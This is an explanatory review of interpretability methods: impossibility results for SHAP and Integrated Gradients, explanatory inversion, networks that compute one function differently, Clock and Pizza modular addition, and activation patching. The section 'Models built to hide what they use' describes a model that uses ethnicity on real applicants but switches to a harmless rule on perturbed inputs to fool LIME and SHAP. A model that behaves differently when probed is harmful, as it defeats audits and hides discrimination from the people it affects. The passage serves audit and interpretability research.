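In *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) prove a limit on methods with two properties, even when the features are independent.

A method is *complete* if its scores always add up to the difference between the model's output and its average output over the baseline:

φ₁ + φ₂ + … = f(x) − E[f(X)].

A method is *linear* if, whenever the model is a sum of single-feature functions, each feature gets the score it would get if its own function were the whole model. SHAP has both properties, and so does Integrated Gradients, which adds up the model's slope along a straight line from the baseline to the input. The theorem limits how much a user can learn from a method that has both. Caraker and colleagues summarise it as a proof that the two properties cannot coexist, but SHAP is a counterexample.

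The user in question wants to know how the output changes when one feature moves a short distance up or down from its present value. The theorem makes two assumptions:

- The feature is continuous and has room to move in both directions, and the baseline includes values beyond that short interval.
- The class of possible models is rich enough to combine any behaviour of interest inside the interval with simple functions, made of two linear pieces, outside it. Neural networks of reasonable size meet this condition, but linear models do not.

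Models with only one feature are enough to show why the scores fail. In this example, the feature is uniformly distributed from 0 to 1 in the baseline, and its present value is 0.5. One model, f(x) = x, rises with the feature; another, f(x) = 1 − x, falls; and a third, f(x) = 0.5, ignores it. Because there is only one feature, completeness requires its score to equal the output minus the average output. All three models output 0.5 and average 0.5, so the feature's score is 0 in each.

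Each model can be left unchanged between 0.4 and 0.6 but altered outside that interval so that its output falls in a straight line to 0 at each end. The average output then falls to 0.3 and all three scores become 0.2, although the models behave as before near the present value. Scores of 0 and 0.2 are therefore each compatible with rising, falling and flat behaviour there. Other changes outside the interval can produce any other score. The argument extends to many features because, when a model uses only one of them, linearity gives that feature the same score as in the one-feature case.

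A rule for reading the scores cannot distinguish between two models with the same score. If it labels every rising model "rising" at least 70% of the time, it must also label some falling model "rising" at least 70% of the time. Its sensitivity and specificity therefore cannot add up to more than 1, which is the total a coin toss achieves.

This is a worst-case result, since it requires the rule to work for every model in the class, and training might rarely produce the models on which it fails. To address this, Bilodeau and colleagues first consider a simple family of models, f(x) = axⁿ − x with a drawn at random, and show that for certain baselines the sign of the score differs from the sign of the slope at x = 1 between 25% and 50% of the time. They then test trained networks on eight standard datasets, five of them tables (wine origin, credit approval, chess outcomes, protein location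 and the age of abalone) and three of them image collections (handwritten digits, clothing and small photographs).

The experiments used ten trained networks and 20 test examples for each dataset. A feature was moved by up to 10% of its range in each direction to see whether raising or lowering it gave the higher output, and whether the output was unusually sensitive to it. The attribution scores were then tested on how well they predicted these results. SHAP and Integrated Gradients did about as well as guessing in almost every experiment. Plain gradients, SmoothGrad (which averages gradients), and LIME sometimes did much better on the tabular data. On the images, all the methods did about as well as guessing.

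The image experiments treated each pixel as a separate feature, which is a harsh test because people read heat maps by region. The test of direction also checks SHAP scores for something they are not defined to measure. A positive score means that the present value raises the output compared with the average, not that a higher value would raise it further. For a model that outputs −x, any below-average x gets a positive score, even though raising x lowers the output. Still, people do read the scores this way. Bilodeau and colleagues quote a study of clinical trials that took Shapley values near zero to mean that an eligibility criterion had no effect.

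Occlusion and LIME are not complete, so the theorem does not cover them. Their problems with masked inputs remain.

### Models built to hide what they use

LIME and SHAP run the model mostly on altered inputs, which a dishonest developer can exploit. For example, a lender's model could use ethnicity for real applicants but switch to a harmless rule whenever an input looks artificial. The scores would then mostly reflect the harmless rule. *XAI Handbook* (Palacio, Lucieri and colleagues, 2021) cites 2020 work by Slack and colleagues showing that networks trained for the purpose can easily fool both methods.

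That result does not suggest that ordinary training produces such models, but it means that a clean set of scores is weak evidence when the developer who supplies the model has something to hide.

### Explanatory inversion

In *Are We Merely Justifying Results ex Post Facto?*, Tan, Wang and colleagues (2025) suspect a more general fault, which they call *explanatory inversion*. An explanation may work backwards from the output and highlight whatever correlates with it, including features that did not influence it.

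To test for this, the researchers trained models on artificial tables, images and sentences, and added a misleading clue only at test time. In the tables, a column that had been pure noise during training now tracked the correct answer. In the images, which showed circles or squares, a bright pixel appeared in the corner of every picture of a square. In the sentences, where the words "apple" and "banana" determined the label, "peach" appeared in 95% of the positive examples. The models had not learned to use these clues, so the researchers thought a good explanation should ignore them.

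Their inversion score combines two quantities:

IS = √[(R² + (1 − F)²) / 2].

R is the correlation between changes in the attribution scores and changes in the output. F is the average change in output when the analyst masks each feature, weighted by the features' attribution scores. The scores rose in every case below, though hardly at all for LIME on text.

| Model and data | Method | IS without the clue | IS with the clue |
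|---|---|---|---|
| Small neural network, tables | SHAP | 25.7% | 42.3% |
| | LIME | 26.8% | 43.6% |
| Convolutional network, images | SHAP | 46.4% | 62.8% |
| | LIME | 53.8% | 62.1% |
| TinyBERT (a small language model), text | SHAP | 60.9% | 70.8% |
| | LIME | 58.0% | 58.5% |

Tan and colleagues conclude that inversion exists in every task and method they tried because the score was never zero, but even a perfect explanation would not score zero. Suppose that masking either of two features changes the output by 0.3 and that each gets a score of 0.3. The explanation is exactly right, yet F is only 0.3, so the inversion score is at least 49%. R is also hard to interpret. The paper treats a high R as a sign of less inversion in one place and more in another, and a faithful method should produce scores that track real changes in the output.

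The increases after adding the clue are more interesting, but interpreting them requires assuming that the clue didn't change the predictions. A trained network may not completely ignore a noise column, and a bright pixel or an extra word can change its output even if it never appeared in training. If the network ignored the corner pixel, removing it would not change the output, and the pixel's occlusion score would be exactly zero. A nonzero score is therefore evidence that the network responds to the pixel.

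A separate measure compares the attribution scores with the features that determined the answer in the artificial tables. For the small neural network, agreement fell from 88.4% to 83.3% for SHAP and from 89.1% to 85.2% for LIME. The decline is modest, and the measure again judges the scores against the formula that generated the data, not against what the trained network uses. A cleaner test would use a hand-built network in which every weight from the added column is zero, so that the network certainly doesn't rely on that column. The linear models of Janzing and colleagues come close to this, and in them the interventional version of SHAP gives an unused feature a score of zero.

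### Asking the model directly

An analyst with a precise question about behaviour can often skip the scores and run the model on the relevant inputs. Bilodeau and colleagues recommend this and prove that it works for questions such as "Does the output of this X-ray classifier change by more than 1% when the pixels of a watermark change by up to 5%?"

Their procedure tries random values within the allowed range and reports sensitivity only if it sees a large enough change. It therefore never raises a false alarm. It can miss a real effect, but not easily if the model is *L-Lipschitz*, meaning that its output changes by at most L times the change in the input. Such a model cannot confine a large effect to a tiny range of values, so each random try has a fair chance of finding it. For one feature, a threshold ε and a range δ, the probability of detecting a real effect after n tries is

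1 − (1 − 2ε/(Lδ))ⁿ.

With L = 1, ε = 0.01 and δ = 0.05, five tries give a probability of 92%. The number of runs needed grows exponentially with the number of features that change together, and ten watermark pixels require roughly 20,000 runs to exceed 90%. That is a lot for a large language model but not for a small classifier. In the same paper's experiments on tabular data, the SHAP settings combined 500 subsets of features with 100 background rows, or as many as 50,000 runs for one explanation.

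Many audits only need to establish whether changing an input changes the output. A regulator may want to know whether a loan decision changes when only the applicant's sex changes, and a hospital may want to know whether a diagnosis stays the same when a watermark is removed from an X-ray. A perturbation experiment answers these questions directly, whatever happens inside the network. The analyst still has to choose replacement values, but they usually follow from the question. In these examples, the analyst would enter the other sex on the same application or use the same X-ray without the watermark.

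Perturbation tests on language models need a baseline, because the models may react to any change of wording. *Compared to What?* (2026) recommends also measuring the effect of harmless edits, which change nothing in the prompt that should matter. If swapping "he" for "she" changes 8% of a model's answers and a neutral rephrasing also changes 8%, the results show that the model is sensitive to wording but are not yet evidence that it is sensitive to gender.

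## Can two networks react alike to every input and still compute differently?

Even if the baseline is sensible, the features are independent and the scores describe the model's reliance perfectly, the scores cannot show how the network computes its output. A perturbation method gets information about a model only by choosing inputs and reading the outputs. Suppose two networks give the same output for every input. Each query then gets the same answer from both, so the method chooses the same next query and ends with the same explanation, however different the networks are inside. (If the method chooses queries at random, this holds whenever it draws the same random numbers.)

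This *same-function argument* applies to every method that only queries a model, including the direct tests that Bilodeau and colleagues recommend.

### Two networks for one distance

For example, the two networks below each take two non-negative inputs, such as prices, and output the gap between them, |x₁ − x₂|. The function relu(t) returns t, or zero if t is negative.

Network A: relu(x₁ − x₂) + relu(x₂ − x₁)

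Network B: 2·relu(x₁ − x₂) + relu(x₂) − relu(x₁)

In Network A, one unit measures how far x₁ exceeds x₂ and the other measures how far x₂ exceeds x₁. At most one of them is active, and its value is the answer. In Network B, the last two units together give x₂ − x₁, because relu leaves non-negative numbers unchanged. This is already the answer when x₂ is larger. When x₁ is larger, the sign is wrong, and the first unit corrects it by adding twice the gap.

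Every perturbation method gives both networks the same scores, whatever the input and baseline, as long as no value is negative. For example, at (3,1) with (0,0) as the baseline, both networks have occlusion scores of 1 and −1 and Shapley values of 2 and 0.

Both networks contain the unit relu(x₁ − x₂), so a researcher with access to the inside can delete it from each.

| Output at (1,0) | Network A | Network B |
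|---|---|---|
| Network intact | 1 | 1 |
| relu(x₁ − x₂) set to zero | 0 | −1 |

Deleting the unit removes the whole answer in Network A, but in Network B it uncovers a negative contribution that the unit had been outweighing. This intervention on a single component therefore distinguishes two networks that respond identically to every permitted input.

The two networks can differ when an input is negative. At (−1,0), Network A outputs 1 and Network B outputs 0, so an analyst who used a negative baseline would see a difference. Adding two units to Network B removes this difference. If we replace relu(x₂) with relu(x₂) − relu(−x₂), which equals x₂, and do the same for relu(x₁), the resulting five-unit network matches Network A for all inputs. Deleting the first unit of this five-unit network still gives −1 at (1,0).

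### Ignoring the inside on purpose

Some designers of attribution methods, including Chattopadhyay and colleagues, do not want their methods to distinguish between networks that compute the same function differently. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017) introduced Integrated Gradients in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*. They require that two networks with equal outputs for all inputs always get identical attributions, and they call this requirement *implementation invariance*. Attributions must therefore ignore every aspect of how a network implements its function, as *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (2023) explains.

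The requirement is reasonable because attribution divides the credit for an output among the inputs, a task that can be defined without reference to the network's layers. Also, when a network has more weights than it needs, training may reach different sets of weights that give the same function, depending on where it started. Sundararajan and colleagues think it undesirable for the explanation to depend on which set training reaches. They criticise DeepLift and layer-wise relevance propagation, two methods that pass credit backwards through the layers, because these can give equivalent networks different scores. *Explaining Explanations* (2020) makes the same objection to a method that reads interactions between features off a network's first layer, since two networks can represent the same function with very different first layers.

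The requirement suits questions about feature reliance, because Networks A and B depend on their inputs in exactly the same way. A method that violates the requirement is not necessarily mechanistic. If layer-wise relevance propagation scored two equivalent networks differently, a researcher would learn that they differ internally, but not which component does what.

### When a function does fix the weights

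In some networks, the function limits how much the inside can vary, though the example may suggest otherwise. Two changes never alter the function of a network built from relu units: reordering the neurons in a layer, and multiplying a neuron's incoming weights and bias by a positive number while dividing its outgoing weights by the same number. Neither creates a new mechanism. Mathematicians call a set of weights *identifiable* if these are the only ways to change it without changing the function.

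*Parameter identifiability of a deep feedforward ReLU neural network* (2021) reviews conditions under which the outputs for all possible inputs determine a deep network's layout, weights and biases. In *Most ReLU Networks Admit Identifiable Parameters*, Grillo and Montúfar (2026) prove that every layout with at least two inputs, and at least two neurons in each hidden layer, has some identifiable weights. These weights fill an open region, so small changes to them stay inside it. Most layouts also have a region of weights whose functions a shallower network of any width can compute only if its own weights satisfy special relationships. A function can therefore carry information about how many layers produced it.

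"Most" in the title refers to layouts, and the theorem does not establish that most trained networks have identifiable weights. Grillo and Montúfar also find regions where the weights can vary continuously without changing the function, even though no smaller version of the network could compute it. Spare neurons add more ways to change the weights without changing the function. Adding three idle units to Network A gives it the same layout as the five-unit Network B, so neither network's weights are identifiable in that layout.

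These theorems weaken the same-function argument only for someone who knows the function exactly, over an infinite range of inputs, and who knows or can rule out the alternative layouts. A list of attribution scores provides far less information than that. Even complete success would only recover the weights, which a researcher with the model file already has.

### A loop and a chain

In *Same behavior, different mechanism*, He, Wu and colleagues (2026) constructed two networks, one that feeds its activity back into itself and one that only passes it forward. Each has four units that are either on or off and update in steps.

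In the recurrent network, each unit takes input from the other three, and the rule is that it switches on if an odd number of them are on. The four units follow this rule with probabilities of 0.78, 0.80, 0.83 and 0.85. In the feed-forward chain, the first unit switches on with probability 0.5, and each later unit copies the one before it with probability 0.697. The experimenter sets the starting states and waits for two updates. In both networks, the input is the starting state of unit 1. The output is the final state of unit 1 in the recurrent network and of unit 3 in the chain.

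It is not obvious that the recurrent network transmits its input at all. At the second update, unit 1 reads units 2, 3 and 4, each of which has just read unit 1 and two of the others. The starting states of units 2, 3 and 4 therefore enter twice each and cancel, because only odd or even matters. Unit 1's starting state enters three times, which has the same effect as once. Without errors, the output would equal the input. Four computations along the way can go wrong, and the output still equals the input if an even number of them do. The probability of this is

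½ × (1 + 0.56 × 0.60 × 0.66 × 0.70) ≈ 0.578,

where each factor is twice a unit's reliability minus one. In the chain, the output equals the input if both copying steps succeed or both fail, with probability 0.697² + 0.303² ≈ 0.578. The copying reliability was chosen to produce this match, which is exact and holds from all 16 starting states.

More trials therefore don't help. If a test for a loop raises a false alarm at most 5% of the time, it will also report a loop at most 5% of the time when applied to the inputs and outputs of the real recurrent network, whether the experimenter runs ten trials or ten million. He and colleagues summarise the internal difference with *integrated information*, which measures how much influence a system loses over its own states when someone cuts the system in the least damaging way. It is 0.28 bits for the recurrent network and 0 for the chain. One theory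 identifies this quantity with consciousness, which is contested, but here it serves only as a property of the wiring.

Recording one internal unit distinguishes the two networks. After the first update, unit 2 of the chain is a noisy copy of the input, while unit 2 of the recurrent network also depends on units 3 and 4. With a sensor that errs in 10% of trials, about 17 trials give odds of 20 to 1 in favour of the right network. Recording all four units reduces this to about four trials.

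The two networks match only at a delay of two updates. If the experimenter compares unit 1 of the recurrent network with the corresponding unit of the chain, the probabilities of an output can differ by as much as 0.477 after one update and 0.074 after three. A behavioural experiment at a different delay can therefore distinguish the networks, while repeating the experiment at two updates cannot, however many times it is run. However, He and colleagues prove that for any delay fixed in advance, every recurrent network of this type has a feed-forward counterpart that matches it at that delay. They build the counterpart by giving each time step its own layer of units.

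Also, 17 trials are enough only because the experimenter has just two candidates to choose between. If the wiring were unknown, many networks would fit one unit's record. Even with three of the four units recorded after a single update, networks whose integrated information differs by up to 1.13 bits can produce identical data.

### Equal accuracy is a weaker condition

Researchers rarely know that two trained networks compute the same function. They usually know only that the networks are about equally accurate, meaning that their top answers are right on about the same share of test questions. Two networks that both score 99% may miss different questions, assign different probabilities to the answers they share, and behave quite differently on inputs outside the test.

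He and colleagues trained 30 small recurrent networks to read six binary digits and report, after each one, whether the number of 1s so far was odd. All 30 reached 100% accuracy. To find how many of a network's six hidden units carried the running answer, the researchers ran the network on two beginnings of a sequence, copied the activations of some units from the second run into the first, and checked whether the network continued as if it had read the second beginning. The *circuit size* was the smallest number of units for which this worked more than 90% of the time. Ten networks had a circuit size of two, nineteen had a circuit size of three, and one had a circuit size of four.

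There are only 64 possible sequences, so networks with perfect accuracy agree on every label. They may still assign different probabilities, which the experiment did nothing to equalise. The experiment therefore shows only that the labels don't determine circuit size. The output probabilities might have predicted some of the differences in size.

The same study compared six language models on unfinished sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store ...", where the right next word is "Mary". One model was GPT-2 small, which OpenAI released in 2019. The other five had the same architecture and differed from one another only in the random seed used in training. This time the researchers copied the outputs of attention heads between two prompts with different right answers. The middle columns show how often the model switched to the other prompt's answer, as a share of trials.

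| Model | Accuracy | Best pair of heads | Best three heads | Heads needed to exceed 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 99.6% | 46.6% | 90.5% | 3 |
| Seed 21 | 99.2% | 96.3% | 99.7% | 2 |
| Seed 49 | 98.9% | 90.7% | 99.2% | 2 |
| Seed 81 | 99.7% | 97.5% | 99.9% | 2 |
| Seed 343 | 99.5% | 90.5% | 99.0% | 2 |
| Seed 777 | 99.8% | 95.6% | 99.7% | 2 |

The contrast is less sharp than the last column makes it look. With a threshold of 95%, seeds 49 and 343 would need three heads and the other three seeds would still need two. The five models also look rather similar in layout, since the best pair in each has one head in layer 8 and the other one or two layers later. GPT-2 small is the clearer exception because its best pair works less than half the time. A different organisation also trained it, so random initialisation is not the only possible explanation for the difference.

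Size doesn't explain such differences either. Three Qwen2.5 models name the capitals of countries with at least 99.9% accuracy, but the 1.5-billion-parameter model needs two heads at the 90% threshold, while the 0.5-billion and 3-billion models each need three.

### Clock and Pizza

Counting heads or units doesn't reveal much about what they do. Researchers have gone much further with *modular addition*, the arithmetic of a clock face, on which 10 + 3 = 1. The task is small enough to try every input, yet researchers disagree about whether networks that give the same answers run the same algorithm.

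Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, trained transformers to add whole numbers from 0 to 58 modulo 59. A network receives two numbers, a and b, and outputs a score for each candidate answer c. It represents each number by an *embedding*, a learned list of values. In the networks the researchers analysed most closely, training had arranged the 59 embeddings in several circles. On each circle, the number a sits at the angle wa, where w = 2πk/59 and k is a whole number specific to that circle.

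Neel Nanda and colleagues had already described one way to add with such circles, now called the *Clock* algorithm:

1. Place the two numbers at (cos wa, sin wa) and (cos wb, sin wb).
2. Add the angles by multiplying coordinates: cos w(a+b) = cos wa · cos wb − sin wa · sin wb, and sin w(a+b) = sin wa · cos wb + cos wa · sin wb.
3. Score each candidate c by how close its angle is to the result.

The score is

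Q(Clock) = cos(w(a + b − c)),

which is highest when c is the right answer. The second step needs multiplication. Attention can supply it, because an attention head multiplies the information it carries by weights that also depend on the input.

Zhong and colleagues described an alternative that does without this multiplication, the *Pizza* algorithm:

1. Place the two numbers on the circle as before.
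2. Take the midpoint between them, which is cos(w(a−b)/2) × (cos(w(a+b)/2), sin(w(a+b)/2)).
3. Work out which line through the centre the midpoint lies on, and score each candidate accordingly.

All pairs with the same sum have midpoints on the same line, so the line reveals the answer, rather as if the circle were a pizza and the network had to find the slice. The midpoint's angle is half of what is needed, but the approximation |cos t| − |sin t| ≈ cos 2t doubles it. Absolute values are easy for a network, since Network A computed one with two relu units. The resulting score is

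Q(Pizza) = |cos(w(a − b)/2)| × cos(w(a + b − c)).

The extra factor is the midpoint's distance from the centre. When that distance is zero, the algorithm cannot recover the sum from that circle. On an ordinary clock face, 1 is opposite 7 and 2 is opposite 8, so both midpoints fall on the centre even though the sums are 8 and 10. A network can compensate by using other circles, on which the same numbers are no longer opposite.

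With enough circles, both algorithms answer all 3,481 questions correctly. An explanation based on those answers would be the same for both algorithms. It would show that both a and b matter, because changing either always changes the sum. But the algorithms' output scores for the right answer, c = a + b, differ. The Clock formula always gives 1, while the Pizza formula gives a score that depends on how far apart a and b are.

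The main comparison was between a standard one-layer transformer and one with *uniform attention*, which gives every position equal weight and so cannot multiply in the way the Clock requires. Two measures summarise the results. *Gradient symmetricity* is the average cosine similarity between two gradients of an output score, one with respect to the embedding of a and one with respect to the embedding of b:

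s = average of sim(∂Q/∂Eₐ, ∂Q/∂E_b).

In the Pizza algorithm, the score depends only on the sum of the two embeddings, so a small change to either has the same effect and s is close to 1. In the Clock, the effect of changing one embedding depends on the other, and s is lower. *Distance irrelevance* uses only the scores of right answers. It is the standard deviation of these scores among pairs with the same difference a − b, averaged over all differences and divided by the standard deviation over all pairs. A low value means that a − b accounts for most of the variation in these scores, as the Pizza formula predicts.

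| Measure | Pizza pattern | Clock pattern | Uniform attention | Standard attention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient symmetricity | close to 1 | lower | 0.99 | 0.33 |
| Distance irrelevance | typically 0 to 0.4 | typically 0.4 to 1 | 0.17 | 0.85 |

The second measure, distance irrelevance, is better at detecting a Pizza than a Clock. An exact Clock would give every right answer the same score, so distance irrelevance would be zero divided by zero. In the standard network, the scores varied, mostly with the sum a + b, which the Clock formula does not predict. Zhong and colleagues suspect that imprecision in the last step causes this variation.

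Another intervention kept only one circle of each network's embeddings and discarded the rest. The uniform-attention network then failed completely at certain differences between a and b, as expected from the Pizza's weak spot, whereas the standard network's accuracy did not depend on the difference. With three circles kept, the uniform-attention network got 91.4% of sums right and the standard one got them all. For the uniform-attention network with a single circle, the Pizza formula explained about 99% of the variance in the output scores. The Clock formula, which this network is thought not to use, still explained 75%, so a fairly good fit would have been weak evidence without a rival formula for comparison.

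When the researchers blended the two designs, trained networks switched from one pattern to the other at a fairly sharp point as the share of standard attention rose. The switch came later in wider networks, and some networks fell between the two patterns. This account also doesn't cover many networks, since only 34% of the one-layer transformers had circular embeddings, as did only 6% to 12% of those with two to four layers.

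### What output scores can rule out

Anyone who can enter two numbers into a network and read its 59 scores can calculate distance irrelevance, without access to the network's internals. This is consistent with the same-function argument, because networks with different scores compute different functions, even if their answers always agree. An audit that records only the answers misses this evidence.

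The evidence can be quite strong when analysts know from theory what to look for. Zhong and colleagues prove that any expression that adds sines and cosines of two angles, and treats the two angles alike, contains the factor cos((x − y)/2). This factor must therefore appear when a network only adds two points on a circle. If the scores from a single circle lack the corresponding pattern, the analyst can reject plain addition as an account of that circle.

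That argument starts from circular embeddings, though, which researchers found by looking inside the networks. Someone with only the scores would not know to look for the factor. The pattern can also rule out some circuits but can't identify one, since different arrangements of neurons can produce it. The networks in the study used a more complicated circuit than the textbook version with two absolute values. The paper therefore defines a Pizza by its output pattern rather than by a particular circuit, which left room for disagreement about what the networks were doing.

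### One algorithm or two?

McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, argue that Clock and Pizza are two implementations of one algorithm. They compare it to the Chinese Remainder Theorem, which recovers a number from its remainders. If a number below 91 leaves a remainder of 3 when divided by 7 and of 10 when divided by 13, it must be 10. Each remainder narrows the answer to a set of evenly spaced numbers, and 10 is the only number below 91 in both sets.

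A prime such as 59 has no smaller factors to divide by, but a network can do something similar with waves. A neuron tuned to one frequency responds to a family of numbers that are close together on the corresponding circle, and several frequencies together single out one answer. In the simplified model, candidate c gets the score

h(c) = cos(w₁(c − a − b)) + cos(w₂(c − a − b)) + …,

with one term for each frequency. For the right answer every term is 1, while for a wrong one the terms disagree and partly cancel. This is the Clock's formula added up over circles. The Pizza's version has an extra factor in each term, but its waves peak at the same place.

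McCracken and colleagues prove that the number of frequencies needed for a clear winner grows only logarithmically with the modulus, and the counts in their trained networks closely follow a logarithmic curve. They also replaced first-layer neurons with fitted waves in networks of one to four layers, under many training settings, and accuracy often stayed at 100%. They compare their networks to programs that run breadth-first search, which explores a network of points by visiting the nearest ones first. Two such programs may have different machine code because one stores the waiting points in a queue and the other in a linked list, but they still run the same algorithm.

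This account is general, but it excludes some networks. In networks with one hidden layer and no learned embeddings, the number of frequencies is about half the modulus, far more than its logarithm. Adding a layer or learned embeddings lowers the number, and the researchers say they don't know why.

Later the same year, Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025), in *On the Geometry and Topology of Representations*, made a bolder claim: the Clock, as described, does not naturally occur in these networks at all. They start from the finding that the input to a typical first-layer neuron is roughly one wave in a plus one wave in b,

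cos(wa + s) + cos(wb + t),

where s and t determine where the waves peak. If s equals t in every neuron of a given frequency, two numbers are enough to describe the whole group's activity, and they are the coordinates of the sum of the two points on the circle. Plotted for all inputs, they fill a disc, which is the Pizza's representation. If s and t are unrelated, the description takes four numbers and the shape is a torus, the surface of a ring doughnut. Neurons of this kind cannot produce the Clock's circle in the first layer.

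The evidence includes the two networks Zhong and colleagues published. In a group of neurons from each, two dimensions captured more than 99% of the variation, and both plots showed a disc. Across 703 trained networks, neurons in both kinds of transformer responded most strongly when a and b were close together, a pattern that was supposed to be unique to the Pizza. The torus did appear in a third design, which keeps the two embeddings separate instead of adding them.

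This is good evidence that the two kinds of transformer share their main first-layer representation, but it doesn't show that they compute in the same way throughout. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues recalculated the two older measures, using every combination of a, b and c for gradient symmetricity instead of a random 100. The two kinds of transformer overlapped on both measures but still differed on average. A statistical distance between the two groups was 0.21 for distance irrelevance and 0.78 for gradient symmetricity, which the paper's table labels "very strong". The second figure doesn't fit the paper's conclusion that the two are very close under all metrics.

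The paper also reports that some neurons in the standard transformer contain an extra term that depends directly on a + b, and describes attention there as a weak source of nonlinearity. So the standard network does some of the multiplying the Clock requires, on top of a representation like the Pizza's. This mixture might explain why keeping a single circle hurt the two networks so differently. A shared disc alone would not explain that. Zhong and colleagues seem to have been right that the networks differ, but wrong to treat the Clock as a full description of the standard one.

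### Same at which level?

Whether the two kinds of transformer compute differently depends on the level of description, and much of the disagreement goes away once each claim is made at a stated level. The two kinds give the same answers and, according to McCracken and colleagues, follow the same abstract procedure. They also share a first-layer representation, but they differ in how much multiplication their attention performs and in their output scores.

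The networks can differ at a still finer level while the algorithm stays fixed. Sager, Vilimelis Aceituno and colleagues (2026), in *Grokking Can Be Steered*, trained networks on addition modulo 31 and changed only the learning rule. Ordinary training gives some neurons much larger corrections than others. In the modified version, every neuron in the first hidden layer received a correction of the same size. The researchers then calculated an effective number of neurons from the strength aⱼ of each neuron's outgoing weights:

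effective number = (Σaⱼ)² / Σaⱼ².

The effective number of neurons equals the full number if all are equally strong, and 1 if a single neuron has all the strength. Out of 256 neurons, the effective number was about 154 with ordinary training and about 254 with the modified rule. Test accuracy was 99.8% with ordinary training and 97.6% with the modified rule. Both networks computed with waves on circles, and for each network, a trigonometric formula fitted to the output scores classified every unseen pair correctly.

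The two networks add in the same way but respond differently to interventions. The spread-out network kept more of its accuracy when the researchers deleted neurons at random. The concentrated one could lose more neurons to deliberate pruning, and it learned subtraction about twice as fast, largely by drawing on neurons it had hardly used for addition.

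## How do patching and ablation find the parts that carry an effect?

Deleting a word from a network's input changes every activation that depends on the word, and those changes produce the new output. A perturbation method runs the network on both versions of the input and records only the outputs. In *activation patching*, researchers with access to the network's internals also save the activations, copy one of them from one run into the other, and measure how much of the change in output this reproduces. This lets them use an input perturbation to test individual components of the network.

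### Three runs

Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, explain the method with the prompts "The Colosseum is in" and "The Louvre is in". A language model that completes the first with "Rome" and the second with "Paris" must represent the landmark somewhere. To find out where, a researcher runs the model three times:

1. **Clean run.** Run the Colosseum prompt and save the activations.
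2. **Corrupted run.** Run the Louvre prompt and record the output.
3. **Patched run.** Run the Louvre prompt again, but overwrite one component's activation with its saved value from the clean run. Everything after that component responds as usual.

The researcher repeats the patched run for each component of interest. A common measure is the output score for "Rome" minus the score for "Paris", which Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, rescale as follows:

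normalised effect = (patched − corrupted) / (clean − corrupted).

Suppose the difference is +4 in the clean run, −4 in the corrupted run and +2 in the patched run. The normalised effect is (2 + 4) / (4 + 4) = 0.75, so restoring this one component recovers three-quarters of the change.

The number usually lies between 0 and 1, but it can fall outside that range. Networks A and B both compute |x₁ − x₂|. With (1,0) as the clean input and (0,0) as the corrupted one, restoring relu(x₁ − x₂) has an effect of 1 in Network A and 2 in Network B. Restoring relu(x₁) in Network B has an effect of −1, because on the clean input this unit cancels half of the contribution from relu(x₁ − x₂). Patching therefore exposes a difference between the networks, but the resulting numbers are hard to interpret as each unit's share of the computation.

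Patching works on any kind of input. In *Mechanistic Interpretability of Deep Neural Networks*, Cirillo, Amerini and Cavallaro (2026) applied it to a transformer that classifies sounds. They copied the output of the first MLP block from a run on a vacuum cleaner recording into a run on a recording of rain. The score for "vacuum cleaner" rose from 0.002 to 7.753, and the model's prediction changed to "vacuum cleaner". Patching the second or third MLP block also changed the prediction. The information that distinguishes the two recordings evidently passes through these blocks. But the experiment doesn't show what any of the blocks does with that information, because each block's output depends on a large part of the recording.

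### What the pair of inputs controls

Patching can only find components that respond to the difference between the two inputs. If the prompts are "Angela Merkel is the leader of" and "Joe Biden is the leader of", it finds components that deal with the person. It misses any component that makes the model answer with a country, because the answer to both prompts is a country. Heimersheim and Nanda treat this as a strength, since the researcher can choose what to vary. Replacing the Colosseum prompt with its Italian translation, for example, would locate the components that track language.

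Researchers can also corrupt a prompt by adding random noise to the numbers that represent the key words. Zhang and Nanda compared this with swapping in similar words, using 145 pairs of factual prompts and the language model GPT-2 XL. When they restored five neighbouring MLP layers at a time, the effects peaked clearly around layer 16 with noise, but the peak almost disappeared with word swaps. Zhang and Nanda suspect that noise disrupts the model's normal processing, much as grey squares can disrupt an image classifier.

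The output measure can also mislead. In the example above, the corrupted run favours "Paris" by 4. A patch that damages the model so that it favours neither city raises the score difference from −4 to 0. This gives a normalised effect of 0.5, although the patch restored no information about Rome. Heimersheim and Nanda still prefer the score difference to other measures, but they recommend checking the two scores separately. Probabilities can mislead in a different way, because adding 2 to the answer's score can raise its probability by 1 percentage point or by 40, depending on the starting probability.

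### Restoring and corrupting

The patched run described above restores a component's clean activation in a corrupted run, which tests whether that activation is *sufficient* to bring the behaviour back. A researcher can also put a corrupted activation into a clean run to test whether the component's clean activation is *necessary* to keep the behaviour going.

These can give opposite results, even though they sound symmetrical. Suppose components A and B both feed into C, which produces the output. A and B are on in the clean run and off in the corrupted run.

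| Experiment on A alone | C = A AND B | C = A OR B |
|---|---|---|
| Restore A in the corrupted run | no change | behaviour returns |
| Corrupt A in the clean run | behaviour lost | no change |

Restoring A alone has no effect when the output needs both A and B (AND), because B is still off. When either one is enough (OR), corrupting A alone has no effect because B is still on. Occlusion missed both features of an OR for the same reason, since it corrupts one input feature at a time. In a transformer, AND can describe a head that needs an earlier head's output, and OR can describe two heads that do the same job.

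*Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* (Kadem and Zheng, 2026) describes a well-known 2019 experiment in which Michel and colleagues zeroed each of the 144 attention heads in the language model BERT, one at a time, and found that most contributed little. Some of those heads may do very little, while others may matter but have substitutes, as in the OR case. Removing heads one at a time cannot distinguish between these possibilities.

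Restoring components one at a time can miss some that the behaviour depends on. Heimersheim and Nanda imagine a model that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". An attention head copies information about "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a later neuron detects the combination and raises the score for "Prize". Restoring the neuron alone brings back the full behaviour, because its saved activation already reflects the clean words and the head's clean output. Restoring the head alone does nothing if "Peace" is still corrupted. A researcher who only restored components would therefore find the neuron but miss the head that supplies half of its input, while corrupting them one at a time would find both.

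### What replaces the activation

*Ablation* removes a component's contribution by overwriting its activation. Like occlusion, it needs a replacement value, usually zero, the component's average over some set of inputs, or its value on another input. Researchers call the last choice *resampled* ablation, and corrupting a component in a clean run is an example of it.

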